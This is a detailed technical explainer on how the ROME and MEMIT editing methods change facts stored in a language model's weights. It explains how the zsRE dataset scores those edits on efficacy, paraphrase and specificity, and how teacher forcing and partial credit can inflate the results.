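# zsRE in the ROME and MEMIT papers: efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores

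## How ROME and MEMIT change a fact, and how zsRE was used to test them

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) change a language model's answers about particular facts by altering some of its weights, the numbers learned in training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced ROME, which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts together. Both papers tested their method on zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a 2017 question-answering dataset that other researchers had already adapted to test model editing. The test yields three scores. Efficacy is the edited model's accuracy on the exact question used to make the edit, the paraphrase score is its accuracy on a reworded version of that question, and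 specificity is its accuracy on an unrelated question.

In this literature, an edit is a change to a model's weights meant to make it give a chosen answer about one fact. Editing is useful because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive, but the ROME paper puts a scientific aim first. Its hypothesis is that GPT-style models store facts in particular matrices. If so, rewriting one such matrix should change one fact and little else. The scores therefore have to serve both as a measure of an editing tool and as evidence about how a model stores facts.

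### A matrix as a store of facts

Both papers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Panzer 58, year commissioned, 1958). The triple has a direction. A model handles "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", so changing both takes two edits.

The zsRE tests used two models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector called the hidden state. Each layer adds the outputs of two parts, attention and the MLP, to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each token's vector separately, using two matrices. The first matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and the second matrix turns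 that into the MLP's output. ROME and MEMIT change only this second matrix, called the output matrix and written W here.

The vector that enters W is a *key*, written k, and the vector that comes out, Wk, is a *value*. Any matrix can act as a rough store of key–value pairs, an idea that goes back to work on associative memory in the early 1970s. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the matching values are the columns of V, the best store is the W that minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². The ROME paper assumes that training has left W at this optimum, because this makes the algebra work. Nobody has checked the assumption directly, and nobody has a list of the true K and V.

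In this view, the key represents the subject, as the model encodes it at the last token of the subject's name, and the value represents properties of that subject. The choice of this position came from causal tracing, an experiment that corrupts a model's input and then restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer.

### ROME: one fact, stored exactly

For example, to make GPT-2 XL answer "1958" to the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", ROME computes a key for the subject and a value for the new answer, then changes W so that it maps the key to the value.

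To compute the key k∗, ROME runs the model on short random texts that each end in "Panzer 58", records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and averages these vectors. Meng and colleagues describe 50 such texts in the body of the paper and 20 in its appendix on implementation. In a GPT-style model, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so in a question like this one, "What year was" can affect the key but "commissioned" cannot. Averaging over unrelated openings keeps k∗ from depending on any one of them.

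ROME finds the value v∗ by gradient descent. It keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at that token with a free vector z, and adjusts z to minimize a loss with two parts. The first is −log P(o∗), where P(o∗) is the probability that the model gives to the new object o∗ (here "1958") after the question, again averaged over random openings. The second penalizes side effects, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the altered and the original model's continuations of "Panzer 58 is a". Without this penalty, the search might find a vector that yields "1958" but also makes the model describe the tank as something else. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and the final z is v∗.

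Now W has to change so that k∗ produces v∗. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that makes ‖ŴK − V‖² as small as possible under the strict condition that Ŵk∗ = v∗. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

Here W is the old matrix, Ŵ is the new one, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The matrix C = KKᵀ, whose inverse is C⁻¹, records which directions the layer's keys usually point in. The vector v∗ − Wk∗ is the difference between the wanted value and the value W currently gives. The denominator (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ is a single number, so Λ is a rescaled version of that difference.

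If the old W is optimal, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the strict condition Ŵk∗ = v∗ introduces a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the new matrix satisfies ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update, and substituting it into Ŵk∗ = v∗ gives Λ. The method is usable because V cancels, so ROME requires only C and not what the layer already stores. ROME estimates C (up to a scale factor, which cancels) from 100,000 keys that the model produces while processing Wikipedia text.

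The formula also gives the shift in the layer's output for any key k, which is Λ times the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. When k = k∗, the shift closes the whole gap, and when that number is near zero, the output barely changes. So the edit should carry over to a reworded question about Panzer 58, because the subject produces nearly the same key there, and it should have little effect on a subject with a very different key. It may also change answers about other subjects whose keys are similar.

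The change Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) its name. ROME applies this change at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, and one edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics card.

### MEMIT: many facts, fitted together

A strict condition is a natural choice for one fact. For thousands, Meng and colleagues drop it and treat new facts like old ones, as pairs that W should fit with as little error as possible. Let K₀ and M₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and M₁ the new ones, a column for each fact. MEMIT minimizes the squared error over both sets at once. The same subtraction as before gives the change to the old matrix W₀:

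Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Each column of R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the difference, for one new fact, between the value wanted and the value W₀ currently gives. C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ has the same role as C in ROME. MEMIT estimates it as the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, multiplied by a chosen constant λ. A larger λ gives the old associations more weight relative to the new ones. For GPT-J, λ is 15,000.

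For a single new fact with key k and gap r, MEMIT's update is r(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. This moves the output for k by q/(1 + q) of the gap, which is always less than the whole gap. ROME's update divides by q instead of 1 + q, so it closes the gap completely. As λ shrinks towards zero, q grows and MEMIT's update approaches ROME's. With 10,000 facts, similar keys also require conflicting changes to W, and the least-squares solution compromises between them. MEMIT therefore gives no guarantee for any single fact, even within one layer.

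MEMIT makes up for part of the shortfall by spreading the change over six layers of GPT-J, layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a vector z that would make the model give the new object if z replaced the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 8. (ROME's search replaces only the output of one MLP.) The search runs for 25 steps and caps the size of the change at three quarters of the length of the original hidden state.

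MEMIT then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. At layer 3, it computes the gap between z and the current hidden state at layer 8 for every fact, and uses the batch formula to write one sixth of each gap. Changing layer 3 alters the input to the layers above it, so MEMIT runs the model again and remeasures the gaps. It then writes one fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, one quarter at layer 5, and so on until it writes all of what remains at layer 8. The six shares would be about equal if every write had its full intended effect. Because the writes fall short, later layers make up some of the shortfall from earlier ones, but no later edit corrects the gap left after layer 8. The MEMIT paper's reason for spreading the change across layers is an earlier finding that edits are more robust when the weights change less.

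On GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 7.4 hours. Most of that time was spent finding the z vectors one after another, though a better implementation could find them in parallel.

### How a reading test became an editing test

zsRE did not start out as a test of what models remember. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted systems that pull facts out of text, and their idea was to replace each relation with ordinary questions. The relation *educated_at*, for instance, becomes "Where did x graduate from?" or "What is x's alma mater?", with x standing for any subject. Crowd workers wrote the templates and others checked them. This left 1,192 templates for 120 relations, and filling in subjects from Wikipedia produced more than 30 million examples. Each came with a sentence, and the system had to find the answer in that sentence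 or report that it was not there. "Zero-shot" referred to the hardest version, in which the test relations had never come up in training.

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) removed the sentence that accompanied each zsRE question. Their model, a fine-tuned BART (a 139-million-parameter network that reads one text and writes another), had to answer from its weights alone, and their editor had to change the answer. They chose zsRE over better-known question sets because it has several human-written wordings of the same question, so they could test whether an edit carries over to other wordings. They also reshuffled the data so that the training and test sets shared relations, which means that zsRE is no longer zero-shot when used as an editing test. The new split has 244,173 training and 27,644 validation examples.

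Two more choices by De Cao and colleagues matter for later scores. Human rewordings covered only about 30% of the data, so they generated others by translating questions into German and back. They kept a rewording only if the unedited BART gave it the same answer as the original question. This removes many bad translations, but it also removes valid rewordings that BART answered differently, which probably makes the test easier, at least for BART. They also chose each edit's target answer from the model's lower-ranked guesses, so it was plausible but not necessarily true.

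In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) kept the split and the back-translated rewordings, and they too drew edit targets from a BART model's top-ranked predictions. They paired each edit with an unrelated question to check whether the edit had damaged other answers. In some experiments that question came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, because they were editing models fine-tuned on it.

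The ROME and MEMIT authors inherited this version. Bau Lab, the group's website, offers the evaluation file with the note that it is consistent with MEND, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues built. The sample record in the ROME paper looks like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | Panzer 58 |
| Question for the edit | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? |
| Reworded question | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? |
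| Answer to insert | 1958 |
| Unrelated question | When did the wave hill walk off end |
| Answer to the unrelated question | 16 August 1975 |

The clumsy rewording reads as if it had been through translation. The unrelated question, which the data file tags as coming from Natural Questions, is about a strike by Aboriginal stockmen in Australia.

In the ROME and MEMIT tests on zsRE, the answer to insert is *true*. This differs from earlier editing work on zsRE and from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts introduced in the ROME paper as a harder test. A zsRE edit supplies or reinforces a correct answer, which the model may already give for some records before the edit. The unedited model therefore has its own efficacy score, and an editor's score is hard to interpret without it.

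### The two experiments

The researchers tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 zsRE records. For each record, they edited the original model, asked the edited model the three questions, and restored the original weights before the next record. In a smaller test on two smaller versions of GPT-2, they compared ROME only with constrained fine-tuning. For MEMIT, the researchers inserted all 10,000 facts into one copy of GPT-J, then asked that model the questions for every record.

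Both papers compared their method with fine-tuning and with editors that use a second network, sometimes called a hypernetwork, to predict the weight change.

| Editor | How it changes the weights | Trained beforehand on zsRE? | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT | Gradient descent on the new answer, in the MLP output matrix of one layer | No | GPT-2 XL |
| FT+L | As FT, but no weight may move further than a fixed distance from its old value | No | GPT-2 XL |
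| FT-W | As FT, with weight decay (a soft penalty on large weights) in place of the hard limit | No | GPT-J |
| KE | A recurrent network reads the edit and predicts how to rescale the fine-tuning gradient | Only the KE-zsRE version | GPT-2 XL |
| MEND | Small networks turn the fine-tuning gradient into a different weight change | Only the MEND-zsRE version | Both (MEND-zsRE on GPT-2 XL only) |

KE, short for KnowledgeEditor, is the method of De Cao and colleagues. MEND uses the fact that the fine-tuning gradient for one token in one layer is a column vector times a row vector. A small network can therefore take in those two vectors and return two new ones, without handling a matrix with millions of entries. Both editors train on many sample edits, and the training rewards changes that produce the new answer while leaving other outputs alone.

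An editor's training data therefore matters a good deal. The standard versions of KE and MEND were trained to edit continuations of Wikipedia text, not answers to questions. For a fairer comparison, the ROME paper also tests two versions, KE-zsRE and MEND-zsRE, trained on 10,000 records from the zsRE training split. This training may have given them an advantage. Mitchell and colleagues train MEND by making an edit with one question and then scoring the edited model on a reworded one, which is nearly what the paraphrase score measures. After the re-split, the training and test records also share relations. ROME needs no training on sample edits, so it did not use the zsRE training split, though settings such as the layer still had to be chosen.

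For its GPT-J test, the MEMIT paper kept MEND but dropped KE. The version of MEND came from the ROME work, and the paper does not describe it as trained on zsRE. MEND received all 10,000 edits in a single batch, although Mitchell and colleagues had tried at most 125 simultaneous edits. FT-W changed only layer 21, with its weight decay tuned for 10,000 edits.

The remaining baseline was ROME itself, applied at layer 5 to one fact after another in the same model. The ROME paper had warned against this use and describes ROME as a tool for studying single facts. Repeated editing is risky because, although ROME stores each new fact exactly at the moment of the edit, every later edit shifts the output for an earlier key k by its own Λ times (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. The matrix C comes from ordinary Wikipedia text and does not change as edits accumulate, so the calculation does not specially protect facts already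 inserted. MEMIT has all 10,000 keys in K₁ from the start and can balance them against one another.

The two tests use different models and different numbers of edits, so a gap between a ROME score on GPT-2 XL and a MEMIT score on GPT-J cannot be attributed to the method alone. The difference is greatest for specificity, where GPT-2 XL answers the question about the Wave Hill strike after one edit and GPT-J answers the unrelated questions after 10,000.

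## Efficacy and paraphrase: does the edited model give the new answer?

Efficacy and the paraphrase score both measure how often the edited model's top prediction is the inserted answer. For record i, with subject sᵢ, relation rᵢ and answer oᵢ, Meng and colleagues define them in an appendix to the MEMIT paper as

Efficacy = Eᵢ[ oᵢ = argmaxₓ P(x | p(sᵢ, rᵢ)) ]

Paraphrase = Eᵢ[ Eₚ[ oᵢ = argmaxₓ P(x | p) ] ].

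p(sᵢ, rᵢ) is the exact question used to make the edit, P is the edited model's probability for the next token x, and argmax gives the most probable x. A bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Eᵢ averages over records and Eₚ over rewordings of the question. Each zsRE record has only one rewording, so Eₚ has a single term.

The zsRE test is stricter in one respect than the CounterFact test. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

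### Answers longer than one token

The formulas compare the answer with a single next token, but most zsRE answers have more than one token. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) counted 2,313 such answers among 3,000 zsRE edits (77%) in *KLOD*, a paper on an editor of the same name. Editing researchers usually handle these answers with teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before each prediction. The score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

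Suppose the question is where someone graduated from and the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", which is four tokens. The model first predicts "Harvard", which is wrong. The test then supplies the correct token, "Massachusetts", and the model predicts "Institute". After the test supplies the next two tokens in turn, the model predicts "of" and "Technology". The score is 0.75 because three of the four predictions are right, even though the model missed the only token that required knowing the fact. Without the supplied tokens, it would have answered "Harvard University".

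The released ROME and MEMIT code appears to work this way. A copy of the zsRE loader on Hugging Face turns each unrelated question into a series of prompts, one for each token of the answer, with the correct earlier tokens already filled in. The code very likely handles the edited answer the same way. Unedited GPT-J has an efficacy of 26.4%, which would be surprisingly high for complete answers to obscure questions and is close to the 26.0% that Jeong and colleagues found for an unedited Llama 3 model when they explicitly averaged over tokens. They follow the scoring of the EasyEdit library, which uses the same rule for both the original and the reworded question, according to ZJUNLP's documentation page *Evaluate*.

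### One edit at a time in GPT-2 XL

The table gives the single-edit results from the ROME paper, in percent. The last column, calculated from those results, is the gain in paraphrase score over the unedited model divided by the gain in efficacy.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Share of gain that carries over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 22.2 | 21.3 | – |
| FT | 99.6 | 82.1 | 79% |
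| FT+L | 92.3 | 47.2 | 37% |
| KE | 65.5 | 61.4 | 93% |
| KE-zsRE | 92.4 | 90.0 | 98% |
| MEND | 75.9 | 65.3 | 82% |
| MEND-zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 101% |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 86% |

Efficacy barely distinguishes the best editors. Plain fine-tuning scores 99.6% and ROME scores 99.8%. High scores are expected because both methods use gradient descent to raise the probability of the new answer after the same question used in the test. A high score confirms that the optimization worked and, for ROME, that writing the resulting vector into the matrix preserved its effect.

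The paraphrase score is more informative. FT+L, which limits how far any weight can move, scores 92.3% on efficacy but only 47.2% on the reworded question, so much of what the model learns depends on the original wording. ROME scores six points higher than FT on paraphrase, but still drops almost twelve points from the original question to the reworded one. One likely reason is that rewording puts different words in front of the subject, so the key that reaches the edited matrix differs slightly from the one ROME used. The later layers also have to recognize a different phrasing of the relation.

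The two editors trained on zsRE beat ROME on paraphrase. Meng and colleagues attribute this to that training, and the table supports them. Switching to zsRE training data raises MEND's score by 34 points and KE's by 29, both much more than the 11 points by which ROME trails MEND-zsRE. That training rewarded the editors for carrying an edit over to paraphrases, so ROME's 88.1% without it is arguably more impressive. MEND-zsRE's 99.3% shows that an editor can get the model to answer nearly all of these questions, so bad translations cannot fully explain ROME's misses.

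### Ten thousand edits in GPT-J

The MEMIT paper reports the following scores for a single copy of GPT-J after 10,000 edits.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 |
| FT-W | 69.6 | 64.8 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Repeated ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 |

MEMIT's lead is large, and about 91% of its efficacy gain carries over to the reworded question. Oddly, two editors in the table leave the model worse at giving the inserted answers than it was before editing.

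Repeated ROME edits must have destroyed correct answers that GPT-J already had, as well as overwriting earlier edits. Losing the earlier edits alone would have moved the model back toward 26.4%, but it ended at 21.0%. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%, which supports this. A model that damaged would get very little right without the edits, so most of the 21.0% probably comes from edits that survived, perhaps the most recent ones. The damage was probably caused by interference between successive edits, which ROME's update formula predicts. When Meng and colleagues varied the number of edits on CounterFact, ROME did well with up to 10 and began to degrade at 32.

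MEND fails differently. It sums the gradients from all the edits and passes the total through its network once. On CounterFact, its performance was already declining at six edits, and at 10,000 it left GPT-J nearly unchanged. On zsRE, GPT-J lost seven points of efficacy, so MEND did some harm while inserting little. The network was probably never trained on anything like the sum of 10,000 gradients, so its output for such an input is close to arbitrary.

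FT-W, a simple baseline, beats both of these specialized editors. Meng and colleagues suggest that it does so because its objective "is applied only once", so no later edits overwrite earlier ones. This explains its lead over ROME well, but it is a weaker explanation of its lead over MEND, which also made all its changes in one batch. A more plausible explanation for the lead over MEND is that FT-W could take up to 25 optimization steps on these facts, with a weight decay tuned for exactly 10,000 edits, while MEND made a single predicted change at its default scale.

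FT-W's results on CounterFact also show that token-level scores can miss serious damage to a model. After 10,000 edits, FT-W made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.4% of cases, but the edited model could no longer write normal text. A measure of variety in its word sequences fell from 622 to 294, which suggests heavy repetition. The same measure was 620 after MEMIT's edits. The zsRE test doesn't ask the model to write freely, so a collapse like FT-W's would not show up in the efficacy or paraphrase score.

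### Answering without help

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how edited models perform when they have to generate the answer themselves. They applied six editors to three newer models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b), making one edit at a time on 10,000 zsRE records, and scored the results in two ways. In the usual method, they gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, cut the output to the length of the correct answer, and gave credit for each matching token. In the other, which they call real-world evaluation, they put a short instruction before the question, let the model generate until it stopped, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answer right or wrong.

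The first row below is their average over all the editors. The other two are averages over the three models, calculated from their results.

| Editor | Efficacy, usual | Efficacy, unaided | Paraphrase, usual | Paraphrase, unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six editors | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| ROME | 90.6 | 72.3 | 83.3 | 67.3 |
| MEMIT | 93.3 | 73.2 | 88.7 | 69.5 |

The average drop of 52 points overstates the problem for ROME and MEMIT, which lose 18 and 20 points of efficacy. Much of that average comes from GRACE and WISE, two editors that store new facts in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. Their unaided efficacy on zsRE is between 3% and 14%. The results also do not apply directly to the 2022 experiments, because Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, gave MEMIT one fact at a time, and describe their zsRE edits as counterfactual,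 whereas the ROME and MEMIT papers inserted true answers.

To find out where the points go, they changed the scoring one feature at a time. For this they used Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a dataset that they built from three ordinary question-answering collections. Arranged as a sequence in which each row keeps the changes above it, their efficacy results for ROME and MEMIT are:

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
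| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own tokens (no teacher forcing) | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer as a whole | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides where the answer ends | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last step lowers the scores the most, by 23 points for ROME and 18 for MEMIT. Here the model often gives the right answer but then repeats it or adds something false. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Another correctly gave April 1st as an answer, then added a false claim about April 2nd. The judge's instructions treat a repeated answer as incorrect. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to use the edited model, but it is weaker evidence that the edit failed, because ROME and MEMIT optimize only for the answer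 itself and don't train the model to stop after it.

Teacher forcing and partial credit are closer to the original question, and Yang and colleagues also tested them without the added instruction. With the output still cut to the right length, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME from 98.5% to 96.7% and MEMIT from 96.5% to 92.9%. Judging the whole answer instead of giving credit for each token then lowered them to 95.4% and 88.6%. On the question used for the edit, these two features together therefore add about three points to ROME's efficacy and eight to MEMIT's. With the instruction, they add 15 and 20. Teacher forcing apparently hides more errors when the edit already works less well on an unfamiliar prompt, since a wrong first token would otherwise lead to errors in the rest of the answer.

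To isolate the effect of partial credit, Jeong and colleagues looked only at answers with several tokens after 3,000 zsRE edits with KLOD. They compared the average accuracy per token with a stricter score that counts an answer only if every token is right.

| Model | Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 99.85 | 99.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.90 | 99.57 |

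The differences are 0.24 and 0.33 points. The stricter test still used teacher forcing, but teacher forcing inflates a score only when the test also gives credit for partly wrong answers. If the model's top choice for each token is correct, its own output is identical to the text the test supplies. A model that gets every token right with teacher forcing will therefore also produce the complete answer unaided, provided that it always picks its top choice and the prompt stays the same.

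KLOD's gap is tiny because an editor with nearly perfect token accuracy has almost no partly wrong answers to get credit for, so partial credit may still inflate other editors' scores. MEMIT's efficacy is lower, at 96.7%. If every answer had four tokens and every failed answer had one wrong token, only 86.8% of MEMIT's answers would be entirely right. If failed answers were wrong in every token, the figure would be 96.7%. The true figure presumably lies between the two. Partial credit could account for most of a score in the twenties, such as those of the unedited models.

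The two studies therefore cover different parts of the inflation. Jeong and colleagues measure the part due to partial credit and find it negligible for an editor that fits nearly every token. The larger losses that Yang and colleagues found come from changing the prompt and letting the model choose where to stop, and the KLOD comparison on zsRE tests neither. Jeong and colleagues also ran an unaided test on 500 CounterFact cases, and KLOD gave exactly the right answer in 99.6% of them. But only 1.3% of the CounterFact answers in their sample have more than one token, and they cut each output at the first period or line break, which removes much of the extra text that lowered ROME's and MEMIT's scores.

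### Shared subjects and repeated edits

MEMIT scored 96.7% after inserting 10,000 facts together. Whether that result holds elsewhere depends on how the facts overlap and whether they are all inserted at once.

Because a key encodes only the subject, two facts about Panzer 58, say its year of commission and its designer, have the same key. Let r₁ and r₂ be the changes in output that the two facts require. With both in the batch, and no others, the update formula shifts the output for their common key by

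(r₁ + r₂) · q / (1 + 2q),

where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, as for a single fact. When q is large, this is close to the average of r₁ and r₂. Each fact gets about half of its own change, mixed with half of the other's, and adding a third fact about the same subject dilutes all of them further. The MEMIT paper rules out only direct contradictions, in which the same subject and relation have two different objects, so this kind of conflict can still occur. MEMIT-Merge, a 2025 variant of the method, addresses it by computing one shared value for all the facts about a subject.

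A small demonstration in the MEMIT paper also suggests that the difficulty of a batch depends on more than the number of edits. The researchers inserted the constellations of 289 stars into GPT-J, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 86%. They do not explain why this is ten points below the zsRE result, which involved far more facts.

MEMIT does far worse when edits are made one after another. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits in sequence to each of their three models. MEMIT's efficacy was between 3.5% and 5.2% with teacher forcing and zero on all three models without it. ROME reached at most 8.7% with teacher forcing. Given one fact at a time, MEMIT cannot balance edits across a batch, so it loses its advantage over ROME. In a further test on QAEdit, MEMIT's results improved as the batches grew and were best when all the edits were made at once, but accuracy without teacher forcing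 was still below 30% after 1,000 edits. When the researchers inserted 100 facts in five batches of 20, results on the first batch were good at first but worsened as later batches were added. Each new batch also had worse initial results than the one before.

Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern for ROME in 2026, though they did not test MEMIT. After 3,000 sequential zsRE edits, ROME's efficacy was 2.4% on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 9.9% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, down from about 26% for both models before editing. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to keep each update from disturbing existing knowledge, reached 83.4% on the Llama model but only 42.8% on the Qwen model.

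Fine-tuning produced the strongest results in that comparison. LocFT-BF, which trains one MLP matrix on all the edits in shuffled batches over many passes, reached 99.9% efficacy and 89.2% paraphrase on the Llama model. KLOD, which adds penalties for changing the model's other predictions, reached 99.9% and 86.9%, and its efficacy was still around 90% after 150,000 edits. Both methods train on the whole set of edits repeatedly, so they have the same advantage over one-at-a-time editing that MEMIT has. The models and the number of edits differ from those in the MEMIT paper, so the methods can't be ranked directly against MEMIT. But the results suggest that much of the 27-point gap between MEMIT and FT-W on GPT-J comes from how FT-W was set up, and that the gap is weak evidence that fine-tuning cannot insert thousands of facts.

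## Specificity: does the edited model keep its other answers?

On zsRE, specificity is the edited model's accuracy on an unrelated question, judged against a reference answer. If qᵢ is the unrelated question in record i and aᵢ is its reference answer, the definition that Meng and colleagues give in the MEMIT paper amounts to

Specificity = Eᵢ[ aᵢ = argmaxₓ P(x | qᵢ) ],

where P is again the edited model's probability for the next token. The original model does not appear in this formula. If an edit changes one wrong answer into another, the score stays the same, and if it happens to turn a wrong answer into the reference answer, the score rises. An editor that changed nothing at all would score in the twenties, because that is how accurate GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are on these questions to begin with.

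In the Panzer 58 record, the unrelated question is "When did the wave hill walk off end" and the reference answer is "16 August 1975". The released code uses teacher forcing to test each token of the answer separately. Suppose the tokens are "16", "August" and "1975". The model has to predict "16" from the question alone, "August" from the question followed by "16", and "1975" from the question followed by "16 August". A model without information about the strike will almost certainly miss the first token. But after "16" it will probably predict a month, and if that month is August, it earns a third of the credit.

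The paper and the code differ on where these questions come from. The ROME paper describes each one in an appendix as a random dataset element, which suggests another zsRE question. The code stops with an error unless the question has a label marking it as a Natural Questions item. It also leaves that label in the prompt, before the question. Either way, the question is unrelated to the edited subject.

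### Scores that hardly move

The two papers report these specificity scores, in percent:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, one edit | GPT-J, 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| FT | 23.2 | – |
| FT+L | 23.4 | – |
| FT-W | – | 24.1 |
| KE | 24.9 | – |
| KE-zsRE | 23.8 | – |
| MEND | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| MEND-zsRE | 24.1 | – |
| ROME | 24.2 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | – | 26.6 |

After a single edit, every editor scores within one point of the unedited model, and most of the scores have a margin of error of half a point. ROME matches the unedited model to the tenth of a point, as it does on the two smaller versions of GPT-2. That is a good result, but equal averages don't show that the answers stayed the same, since gains and losses can cancel. A measure called drawdown would avoid this problem by counting the unrelated facts that GPT-2 used to get right and now gets wrong. A table caption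 in the ROME paper's appendix describes this measure, but the table reports plain accuracy instead.

On GPT-J, the specificity score does detect the collapse of repeated ROME, which falls to 0.9%, meaning the edited model can answer almost nothing correctly. The other editors differ little. MEMIT loses 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. FT-W loses only 2.9 points, even though 10,000 CounterFact edits with the same method left GPT-J unable to write normal text.

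### Why random questions miss the damage

ROME's update formula shows where a single edit should do harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, take C to be the identity matrix and k∗ to have length 1. The change in the layer's output for any key k is then

Ŵk − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗)(k∗ᵀk).

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. A key with an overlap of 0.6 receives 60% of the change meant for the edited subject, and a key at right angles to k∗ receives none. With the real C, directions that many keys share count less toward the overlap, but the pattern is the same. Another tank may well have a key similar to that of Panzer 58, but a question about a strike in Australia probably doesn't contain a similar key, so its answer should stay the same even after a careless edit. The ROME paper likewise calls zsRE specificity "not a sensitive measure of model damage".

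The same arithmetic suggests why the score can still detect a collapse after thousands of edits. Suppose each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 1% of a full change, in a random direction. The total shift grows in proportion to the square root of the number of edits, so 10,000 edits produce a shift about as large as one full change (0.01 × √10,000 = 1).

Other facts about the edited subject are most at risk. They share the subject's key, so the whole change applies to them regardless of the question. ROME gives them some protection by penalizing changes in how the model continues "Panzer 58 is a", but the zsRE test doesn't check facts such as which country built the tank.

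### A combined Score with a low ceiling

The MEMIT paper combines the three zsRE scores by taking their harmonic mean:

Score = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/paraphrase + 1/specificity).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its inputs, so an editor cannot make up for wrecking the model by inserting every fact. With specificity at 0.9%, even perfect efficacy and paraphrase scores would give a Score of only 2.7. On zsRE, however, specificity is low before any editing. If an editor inserted every fact perfectly and left GPT-J's specificity at 27.0%, its Score would be

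3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/27.0) = 52.6.

MEMIT's three scores give a Score of about 50.8, which is 97% of that ceiling. The unedited model gets 26.4. Reading MEMIT's Score as roughly half marks would therefore badly underrate it. The low baseline also distorts comparisons between editors, because it makes the Score most sensitive to specificity, its least informative component. At MEMIT's scores, a one-point change in specificity moves the Score about 13 times as much as a one-point change in efficacy.

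### CounterFact and its neighboring subjects

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test the subjects that an edit is most likely to disturb. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to insert, for example that Gazi University is headquartered in Glasgow (it is in Ankara). Before the edit, the false answer is less likely than the true one, so the model usually fails the efficacy test. To test specificity, the researchers searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same true answer, and sampled ten prompts about them. For Gazi University, the prompts are about other organizations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the airline AnadoluJet. The neighborhood score is the percentage of these prompts for which the edited model still gives "Ankara" a higher probability than "Glasgow".

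| Editor | GPT-2 XL, one edit | GPT-J, one edit | GPT-J, 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 78.1 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| FT | 40.4 | 10.3 | – |
| FT+L | 70.3 | 78.6 | – |
| FT-W | – | – | 46.9 |
| KE | 30.9 | – | – |
| MEND | 37.9 | 53.9 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 75.4 | 78.9 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | – | – | 73.7 |

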